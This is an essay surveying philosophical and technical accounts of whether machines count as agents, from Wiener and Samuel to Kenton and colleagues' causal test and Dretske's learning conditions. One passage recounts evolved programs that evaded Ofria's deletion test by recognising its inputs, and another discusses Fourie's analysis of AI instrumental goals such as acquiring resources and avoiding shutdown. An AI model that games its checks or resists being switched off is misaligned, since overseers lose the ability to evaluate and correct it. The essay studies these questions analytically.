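The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he reported that after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, draughts programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He cited this as evidence against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought that the programs showed originality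 and that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Wiener worried mainly about the speed of machines. He thought people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but not in time to stop it. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum production, he wrote, its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

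Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of his reply. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

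Although Wiener and Samuel contradict each other about whether anything new comes out of a machine, they may mean different things by "put in". Everything Samuel's program did followed from the rules he supplied and the games it learned from, but he didn't supply the final weights or the winning moves. He would have been a better player if he had known them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky put the point more carefully in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He accepted that "in a sense" a computer can do only what it is told, but added that people can tell it to search for solutions they don't know.

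Samuel's claim about the will and Wiener's claim about speed are compatible. The bottle factory can ruin its owner before he understands what is happening, even though it has no will. Wiener had written in the early 1950s that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will" but came from human stupidity. Two decades after their exchange, Samuel (1981) quoted this passage and called its conclusion still valid, while accusing the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. They disagreed about how dangerous automation was, but neither position requires machines to have wills.

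The weakest part of Samuel's reply is the idea of subsidiary intentions. Suppose his program gives up a piece to set a trap. Samuel intended the program to win, but he didn't intend that sacrifice and may not have understood it until he lost. The program selected it as a means to winning, much as a guide dog finds a way round scaffolding that its trainer has never seen. Samuel may be right that the aim of winning came from him, but the program could still have some independence of control.

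Wiener's evidence doesn't settle this either, because whether the program beat its maker depended partly on how well its maker played. If a draughts champion had written the same program, it might never have beaten him. The way the program adjusted its weights is better evidence of control, because that didn't depend on who wrote it.

### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues Bello and Ferrucci proposed a test that requires more than surprising somebody. They named it after Lovelace because they thought she was right to ask whether a machine originates anything. They were unimpressed by Turing's reply to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their objection, quoted by the website Mind Matters (2020), computers do unintended things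 because people aren't clever or careful enough, or because hardware fails, and none of this amounts to originating something.

A machine passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story or a piece of music.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke but comes from a process the machine can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced it.

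The second condition rules out lucky accidents. In *The Lovelace Test Responds*, tra38 quotes an example in which a factory robot mistakenly attaches a spare tyre to a car's bumper, and some designers see the mistake as the beginnings of a new kind of car. Nobody would say the robot had originated the design. The engineer Robert Marks, who favours the test, also distinguishes results that surprise a programmer from results the programmer can't explain. In *Machines with Minds?*, he says programs sometimes surprise him, but their answers always result from their programming.

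The third condition is the problem, because it depends on the designer as well as the machine. Suppose two engineers independently write identical programs that produce the same poem. One engineer can explain how her program did it, and the other, who knows less, can't. The second engineer's program passes the test and the first's fails, though the programs are identical. R&D World reports a related criticism by the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who thought the test had no clear or measurable parameters. The test doesn't specify, for instance, how long the designer may spend looking for an explanation, so a program might pass at first and fail later, when the designer finds one.

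We could make the test independent of the designer by requiring an output that nobody could explain, however much they knew. But no ordinary program could pass, because its output always follows from its code, data and inputs. People might fail too, yet if neuroscientists explained exactly how a composer's brain produced a symphony, we would still say that she wrote it.

The test is also about creativity, which an agent may not need. A dog that digs under a fence to reach a rabbit has acted, even if dogs have always dug under fences and its owner can explain exactly why it dug under this one.

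### Evolved programs and a swinging pendulum

Some of the best-documented surprises come from digital evolution. A researcher starts with a population of programs or simulated creatures, copies them with random changes, and keeps those that do best by some measure, often repeating this for thousands of generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories of experiments that surprised the experimenters. They chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such surprises happen, but not how often. They describe surprise as part of the experimenter's "subjective experience", and point out that no one can predict the outcome of many programs without running them.

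In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he selected the fastest. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the fall, but they didn't steer. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle before he measured them. He also evolved creatures that followed a light and changed course when it moved. These did what he had selected them for, yet they have a much better claim to independence of control than the ones that surprised him.

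The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the programs began to speed up again. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. This let them avoid deletion while still copying themselves quickly outside the test. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes did the things that sped up their copying, so some of them passed by luck.

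No program had found out about the test and changed its behaviour to survive it, although it is hard to describe what happened without saying that the programs played dead. Unlike a falling tower, the programs did respond to their inputs. But mutations happened to make some of them stop at the right time, and Ofria's own test deleted their faster competitors. The programs changed over generations, as the vaccine poliovirus did, without any of them correcting anything. Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative but say that it lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, which is a reason not to call evolution itself the agent.

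Surprising behaviour doesn't require a computer at all. A double pendulum is a rod that hangs from the end of another rod. If someone lifts it high and lets go, the lower rod whirls round, stops and reverses in a way that nobody can predict for long. Its maker may know the equations of motion perfectly. The trouble is that tiny differences in the starting position grow very quickly. Suppose an error grows tenfold every second:

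error after t seconds = starting error × 10^t

If the maker of a double pendulum measures its starting angle to within a thousandth of a degree, their prediction of its position could be a whole degree out after three seconds. Measuring the angle a thousand times more accurately would give only three more seconds. Yet there is no more reason to call a double pendulum an agent than an ordinary one. If someone puts a hand in its way, it hits the hand and doesn't adjust its path to get around it.

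### Why unpredictable things seem to have minds

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), the psychologist Adam Waytz and his colleagues studied when people treat things as if they had minds. They proposed that people want to understand and control what is around them, and that imagining a mind behind a puzzling thing helps them feel that they do. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computers seemed to have their own beliefs and desires.

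That is only a correlation, so the researchers also ran experiments. They gave participants descriptions of gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, and varied how predictable each gadget sounded. Participants attributed more of a mind to a gadget when its behaviour sounded unpredictable. They also attributed more of a mind to something when the researchers gave them an incentive to predict its behaviour. In a final study, thinking of something in human terms made it seem easier to understand and predict.

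These ratings may partly reflect an idiom, since English speakers often say that a shopping trolley has "a mind of its own" when they only mean that it won't go straight. But the researchers also scanned people's brains while they judged gadgets, and found activity similar to what happens when people think about other people's minds. This suggests that people were doing more than using an idiom, though it isn't evidence about whether the gadgets had minds.

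Bad results seem to have a similar effect. In *Negativity Bias in Attribution of External Agency* (2009), the psychologist Carey Morewedge had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants guessed whether a person or a computer had made each offer. They guessed a person more often when the offer was unusually stingy than when it was unusually generous.

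The pattern remained when the human partners had no money at stake, so participants were not just reasoning, sensibly, that a person who makes a mean offer hopes to keep the rest. In further experiments, participants gambled and then judged whether another person had influenced the outcome. They were more likely to think so when they lost, even though they knew that winning and losing were equally likely.

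If these findings apply to AI, a chatbot that unexpectedly gives harmful advice should seem more like an agent than one that unexpectedly gives good advice, even if both replies come from the same process. Neither set of experiments tested this. In a related 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some degree of conscious experience, and people who used it more often were more likely to think so. That doesn't fit very well with the idea that people imagine minds mainly in things they can't predict, since regular users should be better at predicting what ChatGPT will do. But the survey didn't vary how predictable the chatbot was, and people who already thought of it as conscious may have been keener to use it.

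People tend to see agents where there are none, but that doesn't show that any particular machine is not an agent. Someone who hears a crash downstairs at night and suspects a burglar is usually wrong, but not always. A louder crash doesn't make it much easier to tell a burglar from a fallen shelf, and a more surprising effect doesn't make it much easier to tell whether a machine acted on its own.

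## What, besides effects, makes something an agent?

Goal-directedness is the leading candidate for a condition that dogs meet and printing presses don't. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of "agent" from computer science, including a 1995 definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi in which an agent's behaviour is "goal-oriented" toward a certain state of the world. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its surroundings, pursue goals, and keep track of its state from one interaction to the next. A printing press meets only the first of these requirements.

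Some definitions of an agent leave goals out. For example, Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it, which arguably includes a mousetrap. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats goal-directedness as one of several dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, so a system may have a lot of one and little of another.

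Goal-directedness is also hard to detect. Many goals may fit the same behaviour, as DiFrisco and Gawne objected about bacteria, and most things can't tell us which goal they have. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to specify what to look for.

### Dennett's stance and Floridi and Sanders's criteria

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking what helps us predict a thing's behaviour. We can use physics, consider what its designer built it to do, or treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. Dennett called this last strategy the "intentional stance". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. The intentional stance doesn't help with a stone, because Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground wouldn't. It helps a great deal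 with a computer that plays a game well, since we can often anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to win. A thermostat is a borderline case, which Dennett described as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

On Dennett's view, we have reason to treat something as an agent when doing so makes it easier to predict, which is nearly the reverse of inferring agency from surprises. If a machine keeps surprising us even when we attribute beliefs and desires to it, we have less reason to call it an agent. Critics object that this makes agency depend on the observer, since someone who could calculate everything from physics wouldn't need the intentional stance. Dennett replied that such a person would still miss a real pattern. She could predict every current in a game-playing computer without noticing that many different currents would have produced the same winning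 move.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three criteria for agency that don't require mental states or free will. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it changes its state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes. Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. For example, Samuel's draughts program is adaptable only from the point of view of a regular opponent, who plays it every evening for a month and sees it give up moves that used to lose. Someone who plays it once sees no change in its rules, and Samuel could see from the code that the rule for adjusting the weights had stayed the same.

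A press fails these criteria because it does nothing until a printer pulls the bar. But *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the criteria don't require a goal. They may be too easy to meet. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three, although they aren't agents. Floridi seems to accept an undemanding concept of agency. In a lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, he describes AI as a new kind of agency that involves no understanding or intention.

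### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on goals. A system is an agent if it would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It stops the water as well as any valve, but in a wider pipe it would be the same size and let the water through.

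They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it chose only with probability p and otherwise slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. Going right therefore succeeds if the mouse doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

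- chance of cheese after choosing right = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)
- chance of cheese after choosing left = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the chance is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 for going right and 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 for going left, so the mouse should go right. The table shows what happens if an experimenter changes the cheese, the ice or both.

| p (moves as chosen) | q (cheese on the right) | Success going right | Success going left | Better choice |
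|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

An informed mouse switches to the left when the cheese usually moves there. It also switches when the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, even though the cheese hasn't moved. If both change at once, the mouse should keep choosing right.

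The mouse must have a chance to learn that the cheese has moved. If the experimenter moves it once without leaving a clue, the mouse will go to the wrong side, but this doesn't count against its being an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that a change lasts for many trials, and they look at what the mouse does once it has stopped learning. With people, the experimenter can explain the change instead.

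Two further experiments show what the mouse wants. In one, the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the other, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, perhaps by carrying it to a random square. A mouse that chooses for the sake of the cheese should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's location.

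Experiments like these can distinguish a goal from a side effect, even when the designers intended neither. For example, a system that recommends content online might push some users towards extreme views. If it would recommend the same things however users' opinions responded, the change in their opinions is a side effect. But if its recommendations would differ depending on that response, the system is adapting to its own influence on users, and Kenton and colleagues would call that influence goal-directed.

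Other researchers had suggested preventing this by having the system aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if engineers build the model from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, which would change the model and then the recommendations.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always choose the best option available, which real mice don't do. Another excludes agents that share a goal. If a robot has exactly the same goal as its owner, the procedure counts them as a single agent, so it can't determine whether a perfectly helpful robot is an agent independent of its owner.

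### Rocks, presses, thermostats and germs

According to Kenton and colleagues, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and the heater stays on. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

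They reach similar conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Engineers often freeze the policy after training. If a program has learned to steer a toy car and somebody then reverses the steering, the frozen policy will keep turning the wrong way, but retraining would produce a policy that turns the right way. The training process is therefore an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't. One exception might be a policy trained on many cars, some with reversed steering, until it learns to try the wheel before setting off. That policy could adapt to a reversed car without more training.

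In the table below, the verdicts in bold are from Kenton and colleagues. The rest come from applying their test to cases they don't discuss.

| Thing | By itself | With its creation process |
|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | **fails** | fails |
| Printing press | fails | passes |
| Thermostat | **fails** | **passes** |
| Virus particle | fails | arguably passes |
| Swimming *E. coli* | probably fails | arguably passes |
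| Frozen trained policy | **generally fails** | **passes** |

If the ink had smudged every page, the press would have kept printing smudged pages, but Gutenberg would have changed the ink. So the press passes the test only when considered together with Gutenberg. The rock fails even when considered together with the process that created it, because frost and rivers shape rocks regardless of the size of pipes. If a plumber had chosen the rock to fit a pipe, he would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together would pass.

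Evolution is difficult to classify. If human cells had different molecules on their surfaces, different viruses would have spread, so a virus together with its evolution adapts in a way. Evolution has no foresight, which makes it seem odd to call this combination an agent, but learning by trial and error can also work without foresight. Anyone who accepts that a training process is an agent therefore has some reason to accept that evolution is part of one.

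*E. coli* fails this test, although it steers itself towards food and has a good claim to be an agent under the three biological conditions. Suppose a biologist altered its motor so that the signal that normally makes it tumble made it run instead. The cell would then tumble sooner when heading towards sugar and run for longer when heading away, so it would keep drifting away from its food, much as the thermostat would keep cooling the room. The thermostat and the bacterium both have some independence of control, since they correct what they do to reach a result. This test is stricter because it also requires a system to change its method of correction when that method stops working.

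A stricter test isn't necessarily a better one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives another reason to exclude thermostats, which is that they only compare the temperature with a set value and never assess whether the situation calls for a decision. Someone could reject both arguments and count the thermostat as a very simple agent, as Dennett's remark about it may suggest. Either way, the thermostat's status wouldn't depend on whether anyone had intended the room to be cold.

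Some machines, unlike thermostats, can adapt without their makers' help. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from the same definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They require a system to act towards an objective, to represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. On their account, a thermostat generates actions but doesn't represent their outcomes or adapt. An advanced robotic gripper meets all three requirements to some extent. If part of it becomes less responsive, it can update its policy to partly compensate. Miehling and colleagues describe this as autonomy about means but not ends, because the gripper finds its own way to hold an object but doesn't decide its own purpose.

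The gripper's engineers presumably wanted it to compensate for faults, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test by doing what its makers intended. The thermostat with the altered heater fails the test by producing a result its makers did not intend. Anyone who inferred agency from unintended results would therefore misclassify both machines. The altered heater also shows why such mistakes might happen fairly often. A system that detects when its actions have stopped working can correct them, so some unintended results occur because the system isn't an agent in this sense.

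### A goal or a mechanism?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system's behaviour. One treats it as a "device" that follows rules from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". The other treats it as an "agent" with a goal, which mostly does whatever would best achieve that goal. They start by giving each description an even chance and then work out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each:

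P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

If the agent and device descriptions are equally likely beforehand, and a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent description and 1 in 9,000 under the device description, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.9.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simple grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the agent description, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. On the device description, it reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Orseau and colleagues report the results as logarithms, which correspond to roughly these odds:

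| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | device | over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

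The calculation favoured the device description for the random triangle, even though its movements were the hardest to predict. The triangle that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon was classed as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route was good evidence of a goal. A simple rule predicts the wall-follower's movements better than any of the goals in the experiment, though we might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls.

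This method gives a different result from Kenton and colleagues' for AlphaGo. One part of AlphaGo is a neural network that chooses moves from the current position and plays well even without searching ahead. To describe it as a device, we would need an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe it as an agent by saying that it wants to win at Go. Orseau and colleagues therefore think it strongly invites the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues think a frozen network generally isn't an agent. If the organisers of a tournament announced that the player with less territory would now win, a human professional would immediately change her play, but the frozen network would go on surrounding territory and lose.

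Kenton and colleagues object that the calculation doesn't work for very simple behaviour. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, "it went right" is already so short that describing a goal can't shorten it. They also object that the calculation uses only what a system actually does, so it may count accidental successes as agents. Their example is the rock in the pipe, but it isn't a very good example, because "it stays where it is" describes the rock at least as briefly as "it wants to block the pipe". A better one would be a long table of noughts and crosses moves, filled in at random, that by an extraordinary coincidence never lost. "It wants to win" would be a much shorter description than the table. To reveal the coincidence, we would have to change the rules of the game and see that the moves stayed the same.

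The calculation does have a practical advantage, since an observer can use it without interfering with the system. Kenton and colleagues' test requires experiments, or at least a good idea of how they would turn out.

### Does agency depend on how we look at it?

These disagreements may have no neutral solution. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can't decide whether something is an agent without first choosing a "reference frame", a set of commitments about what to count. They start with the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, but separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it, and argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice.

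We have to choose where an agent's boundary lies. When a person pokes something with a stick, we may or may not count the stick as part of the person, depending on our purposes. We also have to choose which variables to include when we look for the source of an action, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, we will conclude from their procedure that the mouse's goal is to be in a certain square.

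Goals are even less constrained. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it's a rock. Abel and colleagues say we need a further principle to rule out such goals as meaningless, and the behaviour itself doesn't supply one. Lastly, we have to choose what counts as adapting. If any change in output counts, *E. coli* adapts whenever it tumbles, but if only a change in the rule that produces the output counts, it probably doesn't adapt at all when it swims. Much of the disagreement about bacteria is over this choice.

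Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. They show convincingly that a verdict about agency depends on choices, but they also make the stronger claim that those choices are arbitrary. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from her seat or from the platform, but once we choose, there is a correct answer, and some choices are more useful than others. Saying that a rock wants to convince us it's a rock doesn't help us predict anything new. Abel and colleagues could reply that caring about prediction is itself a commitment, and it is, but anyone who has to deal with a machine has good reason to make it. They mention usefulness as one possible way to choose a frame and leave the question open.

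Some people also have a stake in whether others see something as an agent. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat agency as a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer. They warn that persuading the public to see AI models as agents could shift blame away from the companies that develop them.

Even if every verdict depends on a frame, choosing a suitable one doesn't rescue the inference from unintended results to agency. Such a frame would count any result that a thing's maker didn't intend as the thing's own goal, and any change in its output as adapting. The press would then have had the goal of dividing the Church. But this frame only restates the general rule that the argument already needed, and germs and falling roof tiles are still a problem for that rule. Someone who prefers another frame can also look at the same unintended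 results and conclude that the press isn't an agent.

None of these writers includes the maker's intention in their criteria. Dennett asks what helps us predict a thing's behavior, Floridi and Sanders ask how its state changes, and Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do if its actions had different effects. When Kenton and colleagues include the creation process, designers matter only because they would have built a different thermostat for a different heater. This doesn't depend on whether they intended a particular result.

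## Must an agent be independent of its maker?

An unintended result isn't enough to make something an agent, but it could still be necessary. On that view, a thing that always did what its maker intended would only be carrying out the maker's plan, and the maker would be the one acting.

Obedient people are a problem for this view. If an officer orders a soldier to cross a river and he wades across exactly as she intended, he has still crossed it himself. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor treats her patients herself, just as a colleague whose parents wanted him to be a lawyer does. But the officer didn't make the soldier, and parents have limited control over how their children turn out. A harder test would be someone whose whole life goes exactly as their maker planned.

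### A life planned before birth

The American philosopher Alfred Mele described such a maker in his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana is a goddess who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Diana knows both, so she can work out what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, inside a woman called Mary, and it grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks over what to do, judges that a certain action is best and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

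Mele uses the case in an argument about free will:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

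Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, disagree about which premise to reject. John Martin Fischer rejects the first. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines that two people, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way, and argues that any specific intentions they had about what he would do in thirty years would be irrelevant to whether he was responsible for doing it. Other compatibilists accept that Ernie isn't responsible but reject the second premise, because Diana intended his action and made sure he would do it, and nobody does that to ordinary people.

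They all assume that Ernie acts, but they disagree about whether he acts freely and whether he can deserve blame. Suppose Diana had brought about the same event by arranging snow to cause an avalanche thirty years later. Her plan would have worked just as well, but nobody would have asked whether the avalanche was responsible. Ernie differs from the snow because he weighs up what to do and acts on his judgement, even though Diana foresaw it all.

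Diana differs from a puppeteer, who has to keep pulling the strings, because she does nothing after she has made the zygote. If Ernie is a puppet merely because earlier events fixed what he would do, then everyone in a deterministic universe is a puppet, whether or not they have a maker.

Ernie therefore has independence of operation and control but not of outcome, at least for Diana's event. It is harder to say whether he has independence of goals, because Diana chose a zygote that would grow up to want certain things, but he is the one who wants them.

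### Aristotle's bed

Aristotle's *Physics* suggests one way to tell whether a goal is a thing's own. Fourie (2025) explains in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that Aristotle thought natural things have an inner source of change and rest, while artefacts, considered as artefacts, don't. An acorn grows into an oak by itself. A wooden bed can burn, but because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, somebody has to put it back together. Aristotle also borrowed an example from Antiphon, an earlier thinker, who said that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not another bed. Growing and reproducing are the oak's own ends, whereas being slept on is an end that people impose on the bed.

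Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts, whose ends people impose through design, training and use. Researchers worry that these systems may also pursue, unasked, "instrumental goals" such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, because these would help them achieve almost any other goal. Fourie finds two possible explanations in Aristotle.

Something is hypothetically necessary if a certain end requires it. Nobody has to own bricks and beams, but a person who wants a house needs them or something like them. Similarly, if engineers train a system to plan far ahead and then run it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to do what they trained it to do.

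Unintended effects can also come about by accident. A man goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money, and the debtor repays him. Both had reasons for being there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, an AI system's training and a user's request may combine to produce behaviour that nobody intended.

Neither explanation gives the artefact an end of its own. A system that acquires resources because its task requires them is still serving the end its engineers imposed, and an accident serves no end. Fourie concludes that because people can't eliminate instrumental goals the way they fix bugs, they should expect some and manage them, for example by limiting how far ahead systems plan.

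He also argues that a horse can't become a cow because its nature limits how it develops, whereas an artefact has no such nature to hold it to its maker's purpose. It can therefore go wrong from the maker's point of view while working exactly as its structure determines. If so, we should expect things that have no ends of their own to depart from their makers' intentions, which almost reverses the inference from unintended results to agency.

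Aristotle's contrast works well for beds but less well for sheepdogs. Breeders have shaped sheepdogs for a purpose, but a sheepdog also grows, looks for food and heals when hurt. So a thing can have both ends that people imposed on it and ends of its own. The contrast is also difficult to apply to machines. Even a thermostat has an inner source of change in one sense, since something inside it switches on the heating. Fourie allows that AI systems may have complicated internal dynamics and even modify themselves, but thinks they do so within limits people have imposed. He would still need to show why the origin of those limits matters more than what the system does within them.

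### Does it matter who set the goal?

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, makes a similar claim without drawing on Aristotle. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, except where developers have deliberately added randomness, as they did with ChatGPT. He attributes unexpected behaviour to complex randomness or error, not to any intention in the machines, and gives the example of the stock market crashes that he says high-frequency trading caused in 2012. He therefore also rejects the inference from unintended results to independent agency.

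Rehak is right to reject it, but his positive reasons for denying that AI systems are agents are less convincing. Ernie's universe is deterministic and Diana determined what he would do from outside, yet he acts. Rehak also argues that AI systems are tools because manufacturers adjust those that don't fulfil their purposes. But trainers also correct guide dogs, and a guide dog is both a tool and an agent.

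Rehak's better argument is that an agent needs an internal representation of its situation and must make a conscious decision. If machines can't meet these conditions, the origin of their goals hardly matters. But he mostly asserts that they can't, and his claim about representation is doubtful. A chess program has internal states that correspond to the positions of the pieces, and it uses them to choose its moves. Someone who denies that these states are representations has to explain what they lack.

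The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also think that when a machine seems to have agency, the agency really belongs to the people who made it. They hold that the simplest agents are cells, and they ask who would evaluate whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator. A bacterium that can't keep itself going fails by its own norm, whereas a chess program that loses is no worse off, though its programmer may be disappointed.

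This difference between bacteria and chess programs doesn't depend on who made them. If chemists built a working bacterium from scratch, it would starve without food just as a wild one does. Soto and Sonnenschein might not count it as an organism, because they also think organisms must come from earlier organisms. But it is hard to see why a bacterium that swims towards sugar and dies without it would need a parent to be an agent.

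### Dretske on behaviour and meaning

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that action was behaviour controlled by thought. In his view, an inner state must cause the behaviour because of what the state means. One of his examples is a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account as three conditions for an output to count as an action:

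1. The system has some type of internal state, R, that is correlated with a feature of its environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output, B, when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it. The bird pecks at things as it explores, finds that the pellets taste good, and gradually comes to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. If the state had been correlated with gravel instead, pecking would have brought no reward and the bird wouldn't have formed the habit. So what the state indicates helps explain why it now makes the bird peck. Dretske was willing to say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

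A thermostat also has an internal state that is correlated with the temperature and switches on the heating. But an engineer connected that state to the heating, and the thermostat learned nothing. Dretske's other example, in his 1999 article *Machines, Plants and Animals*, is the scarlet gilia, an American wildflower that changes colour at the height of summer. Early flowers are red, which attracts hummingbirds, and later ones are often paler, which attracts the moths that remain when the birds have gone. Some state inside the plant must vary with the season and cause the change. The change looks purposeful, but no individual plant learned to make it.

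Dretske's account requires some independence from the maker. Butlin suggests that one reason for requiring learning may be that an agent should depend partly on what it has found out for itself, not only on what its designers knew. But the agent needn't do anything they didn't intend. A guide dog that learns exactly what its trainer hoped still meets Dretske's conditions.

Dretske was not consistent about machines. Butlin points out that Dretske discussed learning in artificial neural networks in 1988, but in 1993 called genuine artificial intelligence impossible on the grounds that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Machine learning makes the 1993 claim hard to defend, because engineers write the learning procedure but much of the system's behaviour develops during training.

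### Two ways for a machine to learn

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its training was supervised, meaning that after each guess it received the correct answer and adjusted its connections to make that answer more likely. It developed an internal state correlated with pictures of pandas and learned to answer "panda" when in that state, partly because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

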